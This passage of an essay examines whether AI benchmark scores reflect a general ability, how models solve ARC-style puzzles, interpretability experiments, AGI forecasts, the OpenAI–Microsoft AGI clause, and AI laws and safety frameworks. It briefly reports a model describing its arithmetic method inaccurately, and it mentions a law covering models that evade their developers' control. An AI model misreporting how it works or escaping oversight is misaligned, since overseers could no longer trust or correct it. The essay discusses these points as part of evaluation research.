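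The largest difference from thermometry is that a developer can train a model for the test. Regnault never had to deal with this, but psychologists did. Cronbach and Meehl cite a rule for coaching in schools. If coaching improves pupils' schoolwork as well as their scores, the test is still a good measure of intellectual ability, but if only the scores improve, it is a poor one. Testers could apply the same rule to AI without a theory of intelligence. They could train one of two copies of a model on grid puzzles, then see which copy learns an unrelated game or an unfamiliar office job more quickly.

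## Whether AI test scores reveal a general ability or its cause

AI systems that do well on one test tend to do well on others, so their scores have a general factor like the one Spearman found in people's test scores, and it is often stronger. The cause of this factor is harder to find, but researchers can run experiments on AI models that psychologists can't run on people. For example, they can train a model from scratch on an invented world, or alter its internal workings and see how its answers change.

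### How closely scores move together

To look for a general factor, researchers put test scores in a table with a row for each model and a column for each test, then rescale the columns so that scores on every test vary by the same amount. They then calculate the first principal component, which is the weighted total of the columns that captures the most variation among the models. Factor analysis is a similar method that uses only the variation the tests share.

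The share of the variation that the first component captures depends on the number of tests as well as on how closely they are related. If k tests all have the same positive correlation r with one another, the share is:

[1 + (k − 1) × r] ÷ k

Five unrelated tests therefore give 20%, five tests with correlations of 0.5 give 60%, and five with correlations of 0.9 give 92%. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) gives 40% to 60% as the usual figure for people's scores on mental tests.

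In an early large study of AI systems in 2024, David Ilić and Gilles Gignac analyzed the scores of 591 language models on 12 tests. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that the average correlation between pairs of their tests was 0.73, and that one general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variation in scores. Ilić and Gignac left open whether the factor reflected intelligence or something more like accumulated learning.

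Later studies found much the same. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks and found a single factor that accounted for 75% of the variation. Krakauer had complete scores for only 19 models, on five benchmarks covering general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. The first component accounted for 90% of the variation in these scores.

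Other analyses found more than a single general factor. A 2023 study of 29 models, led by Ryan Burnell, found three factors, roughly corresponding to reasoning, comprehension and basic language modelling. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) found one general factor, but it didn't explain everything. For example, models that did unusually well on a test of common sense tended to do worse than expected on a test of whether they repeat popular falsehoods.

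### What could produce a common factor

A strong general factor can appear even when there is no general ability. Take four invented models:

| Model | Release | Mathematics | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2023 | 20 | 30 |
| B | 2023 | 30 | 20 |
| C | 2025 | 70 | 80 |
| D | 2025 | 80 | 70 |

In each year, the model that is better at mathematics is worse at translation. But across all four models, the two scores have a correlation of 0.92, and the first principal component accounts for 96% of the variation, because the newer models are better at both.

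Krakauer tested this explanation by estimating how fast scores on each benchmark rose over time, then analysing only how far each model scored above or below that trend. The first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%, and all ten correlations between the benchmarks remained positive, so release date explains part of the factor but not most of it.

Training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, could explain more. Developers often release large and small versions of a model together, so removing the effect of time doesn't remove differences in size. Ilić and Gignac found that models with more parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, tended to score higher on the general factor, though with diminishing returns. More compute might improve many separate skills without a single ability behind them, just as a rich school may get better results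 in both music and chemistry because it can hire better teachers for each.

Two other explanations are training data and the developers' aims. Most language models learn from overlapping collections of internet text, so a subject well covered in one model's training data is probably well covered in others'. Developers also know which benchmarks customers and journalists look at, and a company that prepares its model for all of them will tend to score higher on all of them than a company that prepares for none.

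The general factor also depends on the choice of tests. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* treats its single factor partly as a criticism of the benchmarks, since many of them seem to measure the same thing. An analysis can't detect an ability that none of the tests requires, or one that every model lacks, just as it can't detect one that all people share equally. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for storing long-term memories, so adding that test to an analysis of those two models would have left the general factor unchanged. Models can therefore show a strong general factor even if they all lack an important ability.

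Krakauer thinks the factor may be weakening as models specialise. On four benchmarks, the first component captured 92% of the variation among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among four released after developers began training models to reason at length. He acknowledges that four models are too few to establish this.

He also subtracted the general factor from the scores on the five benchmarks and found that the remainders were mostly negatively correlated, with an average of −0.24. He takes this as a sign that specialised abilities trade off against one another beneath the general one. But the average would be about −0.25 whatever the models could do, because the five benchmarks count almost equally towards the factor, which makes each model's remainders add up to about zero. It is more informative that two pairs stayed positively correlated, competition mathematics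 with graduate science and school arithmetic with programming.

A single score can be useful even if nobody knows what produces it. The research institute Epoch AI publishes a Capabilities Index that combines many benchmarks. It estimates a capability C for each model, and a difficulty D and a steepness s for each benchmark, so that the following formula fits the known scores as closely as possible:

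expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s × (C − D)))

Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 140 and a steepness of 0.1. The formula predicts a score of 73% for a model with a capability of 150 and 27% for one with a capability of 130. Epoch can use the formula to compare an old model with a new one even if they have no benchmark in common, as long as other models' scores connect the benchmarks used for each.

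The index is built on the assumption that one scale is enough, so it can't show whether there is one general ability. A new model could be better than its predecessor at programming but worse at interpreting images, and still have the same index. In "Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness" (2025), Greg Burnham of Epoch found a second pattern besides the general one. He named it after Anthropic's Claude models, which were relatively good at carrying out long tasks by themselves but relatively weak at vision and mathematics.

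*From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) calls the analogy between testing models and testing people mathematical rather than cognitive. That seems right for all of these results. They justify using one benchmark score to guess another, at least for models similar to those studied. To find out whether compute, data or a common mechanism is responsible, researchers would have to change one while holding the others constant. For example, they could train two models with the same amount of compute, give one more mathematics and less other data, and see which other scores change.

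### Forecasting success on new questions

An overall score is also a poor guide to which questions a model will get wrong. To address this, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, wrote 18 scales for rating what a question demands, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science, or judging what one does and doesn't know. According to *Scales++* (2025), which builds on their work, GPT-4o follows written instructions to rate each question from 0 to 5 on each scale. A question about the boiling point of water might get 1 for science and 0 for reasoning, whereas a difficult proof might get 5 for reasoning.

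The researchers then give a model many rated questions and estimate how much demand it can handle on each scale. They also train a second program, called an assessor, to predict from a question's ratings whether the model will answer it correctly. The assessor accounts for how easy the answer is to guess. Suppose a model can usually answer questions at level 3 for quantitative reasoning but not at level 4. The assessor would predict that it will fail a level 4 question about the price of a bond, even if none of the earlier questions had been about finance.

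These levels have an advantage over factor scores because they don't depend on which other models were tested. Adding a hundred weak models to a factor analysis could change every model's score, but it wouldn't change what a level 4 question requires.

Zhou and colleagues report that the assessor predicts well on new questions, including questions from tasks and benchmarks it hadn't seen. Microsoft Research, which took part in the work, put the assessor's accuracy at about 88% for models such as GPT-4o. The method is valuable to the extent that it does better than always predicting success. If a model answers 80% of questions correctly, someone who always predicts success will be right 80% of the time without knowing anything about the questions.

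The ratings can also show that a benchmark's name is misleading. According to Microsoft Research, a benchmark based on civil service exams was supposed to test logical reasoning, but its questions also required specialist knowledge. A model could therefore fail them without being bad at logic.

This is good evidence that capability profiles are useful, and it doesn't require a theory of intelligence. But the scales describe demands that make sense to people, and a model may fail for some other reason. Language models used to miscount the letters in ordinary words, partly because they process tokens instead of individual letters. A rater would probably have given such a question a low score on every scale, and the assessor would have predicted success. Predicting the failure would have required knowing how the model processes text.

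### Right answers from unintended rules

A reasoning score is of little interest if the model found the answers without much reasoning. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 articles from leading conferences on machine learning and language processing to see how well benchmark designers deal with this problem of construct validity. They also produced a checklist for future designers. The Oxford Internet Institute, which led the review, reported that only 16% of the articles used statistical tests when comparing models. Burnell and colleagues also list construct validity as one of three main sources of uncertainty in their profiles.

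In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) studied how models solve puzzles like those in ARC-AGI-1. They used ConceptARC, a set of 480 simpler puzzles about ideas such as "inside and outside" or "same and different". They asked OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 to complete each grid and state the rule, then judged whether each rule was the intended one, a different rule that also fit the examples, or wrong.

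In one puzzle, the solver has to pick out the colour in the middle of the input. Claude's rule was to find the rarest colours, sort them by number code and choose the second. The rule fits the examples and gave the right answer, but the codes are arbitrary, so renumbering the colours could break it.

When the models received the grids as numbers and could run code, o3 solved 75.6% of them, while people, who saw pictures, solved 73%. But about 27% of o3's correct answers came with an unintended or wrong rule, as did about 27% of Gemini's, about 19% of Claude's and about 7% of people's.

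Those figures make the difference between o3 and people look more certain than it is. About another 19% of people's correct answers came with no rule the researchers could classify. If all of those answers had relied on unintended rules, the human figure would be 26%, almost the same as o3's, though this is unlikely. People also couldn't have used the number codes, because they didn't see them.

The scores overstated the models' grasp of the intended ideas when the puzzles were given as numbers, but understated it when they were given as pictures. With pictures, o3 completed only 29.2% of the grids correctly but stated the intended rule for 40%. It often understood the puzzle and then made mistakes in drawing the answer.

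Those models are now old. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, tested newer ones, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, on 400 public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. They reasoned that someone who has understood a rule can use it in several ways, so they asked each model to:

- write a program that applies the rule
- tell correct examples from faulty ones
- make up a new example
- repair a faulty example
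- work backwards from an output to a possible input

These three models solved 84% to 89% of the puzzles in the ordinary way. But across all five models in the study, a model passed all the additional tests on only 21% to 58% of the puzzles. On 50 new puzzles that the researchers made by hand, the range was 1% to 8%.

Part of that drop is unavoidable, because it is harder to pass five tests than one. A model with an independent 85% chance of passing each test would pass all five only 44% of the time. The researchers also didn't measure how many ordinary people would pass all five, and most people can't write a program. It is more telling that models often contradicted a rule they had correctly written as a program. The number of tests can't explain those contradictions, though some may have been slips in applying a rule the models understood.

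Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, found similar inconsistency with a simpler method. They generated 1,600 new puzzles, each with ten questions that shared the same rule. The best of the eight reasoning models, Qwen3.5-27B, answered 63% of the questions correctly. It answered all ten correctly on 23% of the puzzles and at least one correctly on 93%. If it had always either mastered a rule or missed it completely, it would have answered all ten correctly on 63% of the puzzles. If each answer had independently had a 63% chance of being correct, the figure would have been about 1%.

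So the model often had only part of the rule, or had all of it and applied it unreliably, and these scores don't show which. But they do show that one correct answer is weak evidence that a model has mastered a rule. The Qwen model is much smaller than the best commercial systems, which may be more consistent.

A comparison with a tiny network supports Chollet's warning that more training data can raise a system's skill without making it more generally intelligent. Mondorf and colleagues trained the network only on these puzzles. With three examples of each puzzle, it got all ten answers right on 2% of the puzzles. With 24 examples, it did so on 58%, more than any of the reasoning models, which had seen only three examples. Its higher score doesn't show that it was more generally intelligent than those models.

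### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

Astronomers could accurately predict how planets move before they could explain why. In the early 17th century Johannes Kepler described orbits as ellipses, and Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity that also applies to falling apples and tides. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a neural network that learns to predict orbits also learns Newton's law.

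Researchers simulated millions of solar systems and trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict where the planets would be next. Its predictions were almost perfect. They then trained it further to estimate the force on each planet, and used a separate program to search for the formula that best described its estimates. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The search found a different formula for each of five sets of solar systems. None was close to Newton's, and three didn't include distance.

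The search program found Newton's law every time when a simple model with access to the true masses and positions supplied the estimates, so the search program didn't cause the failure. The transformer apparently hadn't learned a single law that it could apply to a new question about the same planets.

Vafa and colleagues also ran a small test on o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model a planet's positions at 450 moments and the force at ten of them, without saying that the ten numbers were forces. The models' estimates of the force at the other moments were mostly poor. All three could presumably have stated Newton's law if asked, but they didn't recognise that it applied.

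*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced much of the transformer's failure to how it had learned. Its designers had divided each coordinate into 7,000 labels, so it had to learn that neighbouring labels meant neighbouring places. Liu and colleagues gave their own transformers ordinary coordinates. They also added small errors to the past positions during training, which taught the transformers to recover from their own mistakes.

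Next they varied how many past positions a network could use. When it had only the last two, they could read the force on the planet almost exactly from the network's internal activity. When it had the last 100, they could read the force less accurately but the dimensions of the planet's elliptical orbit almost exactly. The first network seemed to work more like Newton, using the force to predict the planet's motion, and the second more like Kepler, fitting an ellipse to its past positions.

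The network that resembled Kepler made better predictions because fitting a curve to many positions is less sensitive to small errors. A developer who selected networks only by their scores would therefore have chosen it, even though it represented Newton's law less well. That choice would matter if conditions changed, for example if another star passed close to the planet. The old ellipse would no longer fit, but someone who knew Newton's law could still work out the new path.

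Both studies used small networks that learned only about orbits, so neither shows how a large language model represents physics. Liu and colleagues also show that transformers can represent forces. But together the studies give strong evidence that accurate predictions don't reveal how a network makes them, and that its method can depend on a design choice as simple as how much of the past it receives as input.

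### Changing a model from the inside

Finding information inside a network doesn't prove that the network uses it. Mondorf and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-27B had similar internal representations of puzzles that required the same operation, such as recolouring or moving an object. A puzzle's representation was closer to that of a puzzle with the same operation than to that of one with a different operation 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They stress that this is only a correlation. They suggest testing whether these representations affect the model's answers by pushing one puzzle's representation towards another group and seeing whether the model then performs that group's operation.

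Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic did this kind of experiment on the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku in "On the Biology of a Large Language Model" (2025). They broke down its internal activity into "features", patterns that tend to appear when the model deals with something recognisable, such as a place or a rhyme. When they asked it for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the features suggested that it worked in two steps, first from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin.

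If that was right, changing the first result should change the answer in a predictable way. Lindsey and colleagues replaced the Texas features with California features, and the model answered "Sacramento". If it had only memorised a link between Dallas and Austin, replacing Texas should have made no difference.

Anthropic's researchers also studied how the model adds 36 and 59. One set of features estimated the approximate size of the total while another worked out the last digit, and together they gave 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the method children learn at school, adding the units and carrying the one. This is a reason for caution about the ConceptARC results, which rely on rules that the models stated. Beger and colleagues found that the stated rule matched the completed grid in over 90% of the cases they examined, but the explanation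 in Anthropic's study also matched the model's answer, even though the model had used a different method.

The Dallas experiment provides the kind of causal knowledge that critics of AGI definitions ask for, since it lets researchers predict what will happen if they change the mechanism. But it explains only one kind of answer by one model. Lindsey and colleagues said their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Knowing how Claude 3.5 Haiku finds a state capital doesn't explain why it can also write poems and programs, or what a model with ten times the training could do, and a theory of general intelligence would have to explain both.

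Researchers could get closer by using the same technique to run experiments on the general factor in AI models that are very hard to run on people. If a single mechanism causes the factor, changing it should move scores for mathematics, programming and science together, whereas changing the mechanism for one separate skill should mostly affect that skill. A fall in every score wouldn't be enough to show a general ability, because damaging the part of a model that processes the question would also lower every score. A rise in scores on tests that the researchers hadn't used to find the mechanism would be much better evidence.

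## Which decisions depend on how AGI is defined

Researchers may need years to find out whether a single mechanism produces AI systems' scores. Meanwhile, governments are passing laws about advanced AI, companies are signing contracts, and people are planning careers around when they expect AGI. We can see how much the definition matters to each of them by asking what would change if we replaced "AGI" with a different description.

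### Similar questions, distant dates

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) reports their answers to two questions that look almost equivalent. One asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. The other asked the same about every occupation, and the combined forecast did not reach 50% until 2116.

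Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, or be close to it. Respondents to both questions were told to consider feasibility rather than adoption, and to ignore work such as jury service where being human is an advantage. Slow adoption therefore shouldn't explain the gap, unless respondents overlooked the instructions.

The gap has appeared in every round of the survey. In the latest round, 1,580 researchers answered in December 2024. AI Impacts published that round in September 2026, and Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports the results.

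| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

Grace and colleagues say they don't know the cause. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* explains that some respondents got the question about tasks and others got the one about occupations, so few can have contradicted themselves. Only the question about tasks asked respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Respondents asked about occupations had first estimated when machines could take over the jobs of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had named a job they expected to be among the last that machines could take over.

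Naming that last job may well explain much of the gap, though Grace and colleagues didn't test this. The date for "every" job is the date for the hardest one, so someone who expects machines to master 95% of work by 2045 and the rest by 2110 should answer 2110 to both questions. But they may picture typical tasks when they hear "every task" and say 2045. They probably won't do that if they have just thought of a very hard job.

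A 2019 survey, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), also suggests that respondents pay little attention to the word "every". It asked when machines would be able to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. That standard is much easier to meet, since the last tenth of tasks could take decades. Yet respondents gave a 50% chance of machines meeting it by 2060, almost the same year as in the 2016 and 2022 surveys that asked about every task. The comparison is loose because the samples differed.

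A better definition wouldn't remove all of these effects. Grace and colleagues asked half of their respondents for the year in which the chance would reach 50%, and the other half for the chance by a given year. Both groups were given the same definition of "every task", but the first group's forecast was 17 years away and the second's was 34. The forecasts are also very uncertain. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reported the 2016 survey, researchers gave full automation of labour a 50% chance within about 120 years but a 10% chance within 20.

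A finance minister who wants to know whether people will still pay income tax on wages in 2070 can get opposite answers from the same survey, depending on which definition of AGI is used. The change between surveys is more informative because the wording stayed the same. The forecast dates for both definitions have moved earlier in each of the last two rounds.

### What other forecasters count as AGI

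Metaculus, a website where anyone can forecast events, has one question about the first "weakly general" AI and another about the first "general" AI. Each question has four criteria, and a single system has to meet all four to qualify.

| | Weakly general | General |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a Turing test like the one for the Loebner silver prize | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and sound, in which judges try hard to expose it |
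| Language or knowledge | Score 90% on questions about which noun a pronoun refers to | Score 75% in every subject of a broad exam, and 90% on average |
| Mathematics or programming | Match the 75th percentile of students in the SAT mathematics section, having seen few past papers | Solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt |
| Other | Explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Control a robot that assembles a detailed model of a Ferrari racing car from instructions |

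In late July 2026, the median dates on Metaculus were August 2028 for the weakly general system and October 2032 for the general one. The model car probably accounts for much of the difference, since it is the only requirement for either system that needs a body. Someone who cares about office work could drop it and would presumably get an earlier date.

Language models have met several of the weaker criteria separately. But the question requires one system to meet all of them, and it resolves only after a demonstration or a credible statement from the developer. The forecast therefore depends partly on whether a laboratory chooses to test its best model on a video game from 1984.

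The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a panel of AI experts, uses a more demanding definition, under which an AGI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a median 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If they do, the median date is 2050 among the experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with an excellent record in forecasting contests.

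The experts' 2050 date assumes that AGI will arrive, so it is not the year by which they give AGI an even chance overall. Someone who gives AGI an 80% chance of arriving this century, and a 50% chance of arriving by 2050 if it does arrive, gives it only a 40% chance by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5), so their overall chance reaches 50% after that date.

The choice of respondents can affect a forecast more than the choice of definition. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that a group of forecasters gave a median date of 2030 for AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task. That standard is at least as high as the Forecasting Research Institute's, but the date is about 20 years earlier. These forecasters chose to take part in an online exercise about AI progress, which probably attracts people who expect fast progress.

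With a looser definition, some researchers think AGI is already here. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports an October 2026 survey of 103 researchers by the publication Cybernews, which defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those it was trained for. Of the respondents, 22.3% said AGI exists and another 24.3% expected it within two years, but 52.4% said reaching it would take a fundamental breakthrough. Respondents had to decide for themselves how wide "a wide range" is, so these figures partly reflect how they read the definition.

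Letting experts vote on the result avoids writing detailed criteria, but forecasters are then predicting the experts' opinions rather than the event itself. The Forecasting Research Institute had to revise *Introducing LEAP*, the report that launched its panel, after critics noticed that it had presented predictions about the panel's future opinions as probabilities of the events. A forecaster who is certain that AI progress will be moderate, but expects a quarter of the panel to call it rapid, would answer 25% to a question about the panel's votes and 0% to one about whether progress will be rapid.

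A narrower question can avoid most of this. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours, as measured by the testing organisation METR. The median answer was 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public. The groups still disagree, but they are forecasting the same thing. A software company can use these forecasts without deciding whether such a model would be an AGI.

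### The clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

Forecasters can publish a different date for each definition of AGI, but a contract that depends on AGI can have only one outcome. The agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft is the best-known case in which a large amount of money depended on how AGI was defined.

Huxiu traces the clause to Microsoft's first investment in OpenAI, $1 billion in July 2019. OpenAI insisted that if its board declared that the company had achieved AGI, Microsoft would have no rights to the technology that followed. Until then, Microsoft could profit from OpenAI's models. The clause was meant to stop something as important as AGI from becoming one company's property, but the contract didn't clearly define AGI.

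When Microsoft invested another $10 billion in OpenAI in 2023, the two companies added the reported profit test of about $100 billion. The test reportedly concerned a system's ability to generate that profit, so someone might have had to judge a sales forecast instead of checking actual profits. The test also had little to do with the clause's original purpose, because a system could become dangerous or immensely useful long before it earned that much.

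In October 2025 OpenAI restructured, and Microsoft received about 27% of the company. OpenAI could still declare AGI, but a panel of independent experts would have to confirm it. In February 2026 the companies said jointly that the contract's definition of AGI and the procedure for confirming it hadn't changed. Two months later they replaced the contract's AGI trigger with fixed dates.

| Version | Who decided that AGI had arrived | What depended on the decision |
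|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI's board | Microsoft's rights to later technology |
| 2023 | The board, or a profit test of about $100 billion | Microsoft's rights, including its exclusive ones |
| October 2025 | OpenAI, with confirmation by an expert panel | Microsoft's share of revenue, its exclusive rights and its access to research methods |
| April 2026 | Nobody | Nothing: the licence runs to 2032 and the revenue share to 2030 |

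The October 2025 version of the agreement had already limited what confirming AGI would change. According to OpenAI's announcement, Microsoft could use OpenAI's models and products until 2032 even if AGI arrived earlier. Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end in 2030 or when the panel confirmed AGI, whichever came first.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* suggests some questions about any definition with consequences like these: who wrote the definition, who may change it, who gains from the verdict, who certifies it, and whether outsiders can check it. The 2019 version does badly on these questions because OpenAI's board would have announced a result that freed OpenAI from its obligations. The expert panel was an improvement because neither company could decide alone.

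An independent panel still needs a criterion for AGI. In judging GPT-6 Astra, one expert could point to its results on unfamiliar games, and another to the freelance projects that AI systems still fail. Both could be honest and well informed. Unless the contract specified which evidence counted, the panel would have had to choose a definition as well as apply it, and a great deal of money would have depended on the choice.

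A fixed expiry date is about as precise as a threshold can be, and it gives neither company a reason to argue about what intelligence is. But the licence no longer depends on what the technology can do. If OpenAI builds something in 2028 that everyone agrees is AGI, Microsoft will keep its licence for another four years, which the original clause was supposed to prevent.

The change also affected how freely OpenAI's executives could talk. According to Siegler, when reporters asked Brockman in September 2026 whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he replied that the term was no longer a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". About a week earlier, Altman had said that OpenAI wasn't quite at AGI, according to Huxiu. Under the 2019 contract, such a disagreement between OpenAI's leaders could have ended up in court. Huxiu declines to infer a motive from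 the order of events, since companies have many commercial reasons to rewrite a contract.

### What the law counts

Legislators face a similar problem, because a company needs to know in advance whether a law applies to it. The European Union's AI Act (2024) defines a "general-purpose AI model" as one that shows significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. This definition is nearly as vague as most definitions of AGI, but it requires much less intelligence, and the models behind ordinary chatbots easily meet it.

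The Act's strictest duties apply to general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", which it presumes of any model whose training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

A common estimate of training compute is 6 × the number of parameters × the number of tokens in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ calculations, just under the threshold. With 20 trillion tokens, it needs 1.2 × 10²⁵, which is over the threshold. A developer can work this out before training starts, but can test the finished model only after training ends.

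But compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do. DeepSeek-V3, which a Chinese company released in December 2024, used about 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Its training therefore took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ calculations, a third of the European threshold, but on many tests it did about as well as OpenAI's main model of the time. The Act also lets the Commission designate a model below the threshold as posing a systemic risk, using evidence such as its abilities and number of users. The developer of a model above the threshold can argue that it doesn't pose such a risk.

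California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, bases AI developers' duties on training compute and revenue. It defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, including those used in later fine-tuning. All developers of such models have some duties, and those with annual revenue above $500 million have more, including publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risk. The revenue test spares small companies the cost of these extra duties, but it has nothing to do with intelligence, and a small company's model could be just as dangerous as a large one's.

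SB 53 also defines the catastrophes it covers as incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. None of these requires a model to be generally intelligent.

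Neither law defines AGI or superintelligence, and no well-known law in force imposes a duty on developers when a system becomes either. The US defence authorisation act for 2026 mentions AGI in setting up a committee to study technologies that could lead to it. The committee can start that work with only a rough idea of what AGI means.

One possible legal definition comes from a bill that US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025. It describes "artificial superintelligence" as AI that can pursue broad goals by itself for long periods, match or exceed people in most domains or tasks, and potentially change itself in ways that escape human control. A court applying this would have to decide what "most" means, as would anyone applying OpenAI's Charter. A compute threshold may describe what legislators fear less well, but a developer can tell whether a model exceeds it.

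### Separate thresholds for separate dangers

AI companies' own safety policies rely more on tests of what a model can do. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. Each has a "High" and a "Critical" level. A model reaches the High level for weapons if it can meaningfully help a novice make a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI must then put safeguards in place before releasing the model. At the Critical level, it also needs them during development.

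Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy have used similar thresholds. These thresholds resemble the types of AI that Hendrycks and colleagues name, such as pandemic AI, but each comes with instructions for the company.

A single AGI threshold would be a poor basis for choosing safeguards, because different dangers call for different ones. If a model can help a novice make a pathogen, the company that developed it might block questions about certain laboratory methods. If the model can break into computer networks, the company might limit the full version to people who defend them. The company can't work out which safeguard it needs from the model's overall score.

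These thresholds aren't sharp either. To test whether a model gives "meaningful" help, researchers could give novices a harmless laboratory task that requires similar skills and let half of them use the model. If 10% succeed without it and 15% with it, the researchers still have to decide whether five percentage points is meaningful. The company usually makes that judgement about its own product, so the questions in *Definitional alignment* about who certifies a verdict and who gains from it also apply here.

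A company can act without knowing whether a model has crossed a threshold. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said it hadn't established whether the model had reached the weapons threshold in its policy at the time. It applied the stricter safeguards anyway because it could no longer rule this out.

Simple arithmetic supports that approach. Suppose safeguards cost $10 million and would prevent $1 billion of harm if the model has the dangerous ability. They are worth the money once the chance that the model has the ability exceeds 1%. At that point the company is still 99% sure that the model is below the threshold, so waiting for proof would be a mistake.

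### Choosing a criterion for each decision

A sharp threshold is most useful when two parties have opposed interests and a third may have to settle a dispute between them, as with payments, licences and legal duties. The threshold should be something outsiders can check, such as a date, a revenue figure or an amount of compute, and someone should be able to correct it when it gives a bad result. California's SB 53 requires a state agency to review the law's definitions every year, and the European Commission can change the EU AI Act's compute threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations.

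A profile is better for decisions about a particular system, such as whether to release it, which safeguards it needs or which work to give it. An employer who wants a system to handle customers' accounts needs to know how reliably it follows instructions and whether it remembers earlier conversations. The employer doesn't need to know whether it can compose music, although that might affect whether it is an AGI.

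Many decisions need neither a definition of AGI nor a theory of intelligence. Translators who are losing work to AI may need help now, whatever else the AI can or can't do. According to Portfolio, 72% of the researchers in AI Impacts' latest survey wanted more research on AI safety, even though the survey's forecasts for two versions of human-level AI were 56 years apart. A government can fund that research without choosing between the forecasts. *Definitional alignment*, which argues that claims about AGI need an agreed definition, accepts that research on the behaviour and risks of AI systems can continue without one.

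One important commitment that still depends on how AGI is defined is OpenAI's promise, in its Charter, to help a safety-conscious rival that is close to AGI. To hold OpenAI to this promise, a rival would need a criterion that both companies accepted and a judge that neither controlled. The Charter provides neither, so OpenAI would decide for itself whether the promise applied.

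## Why people who agree on the evidence still disagree about AGI

OpenAI's leaders didn't agree on whether GPT-6 Astra was an AGI. About a week before the launch, Altman said the company wasn't quite there. On 3 September 2026, Brockman told reporters that people looking back in a few years would probably date the creation of AGI to about this time, and perhaps to this model. "For me personally, I do think we're there," he said, in remarks that the AGI Society quotes.

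Brockman was vaguer in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the announcement. He thought that either the previous model, Astra or the next model would cross "most people's AGI threshold". He said OpenAI had once expected a single moment that everyone would recognise, but "it hasn't played out like that at all". Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada de la AGI* (2026) reports that he also left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* notes that OpenAI made no formal claim of AGI in its launch materials.

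Huang hedged less when he announced AGI on X three days after the launch. He didn't define AGI, but he did give the number of Nvidia chips that OpenAI had used to train the model. Fortune (2026) reports that he gave the number as 100,000 after deleting a post that said 300,000.

Most of the people who rejected these claims accepted the main test results. ARC Prize had produced the most striking one itself. According to Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026), Marcus granted that Astra had made important advances in areas such as programming, but said that declaring AGI without first defining it confuses the debate.

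### One model, several verdicts

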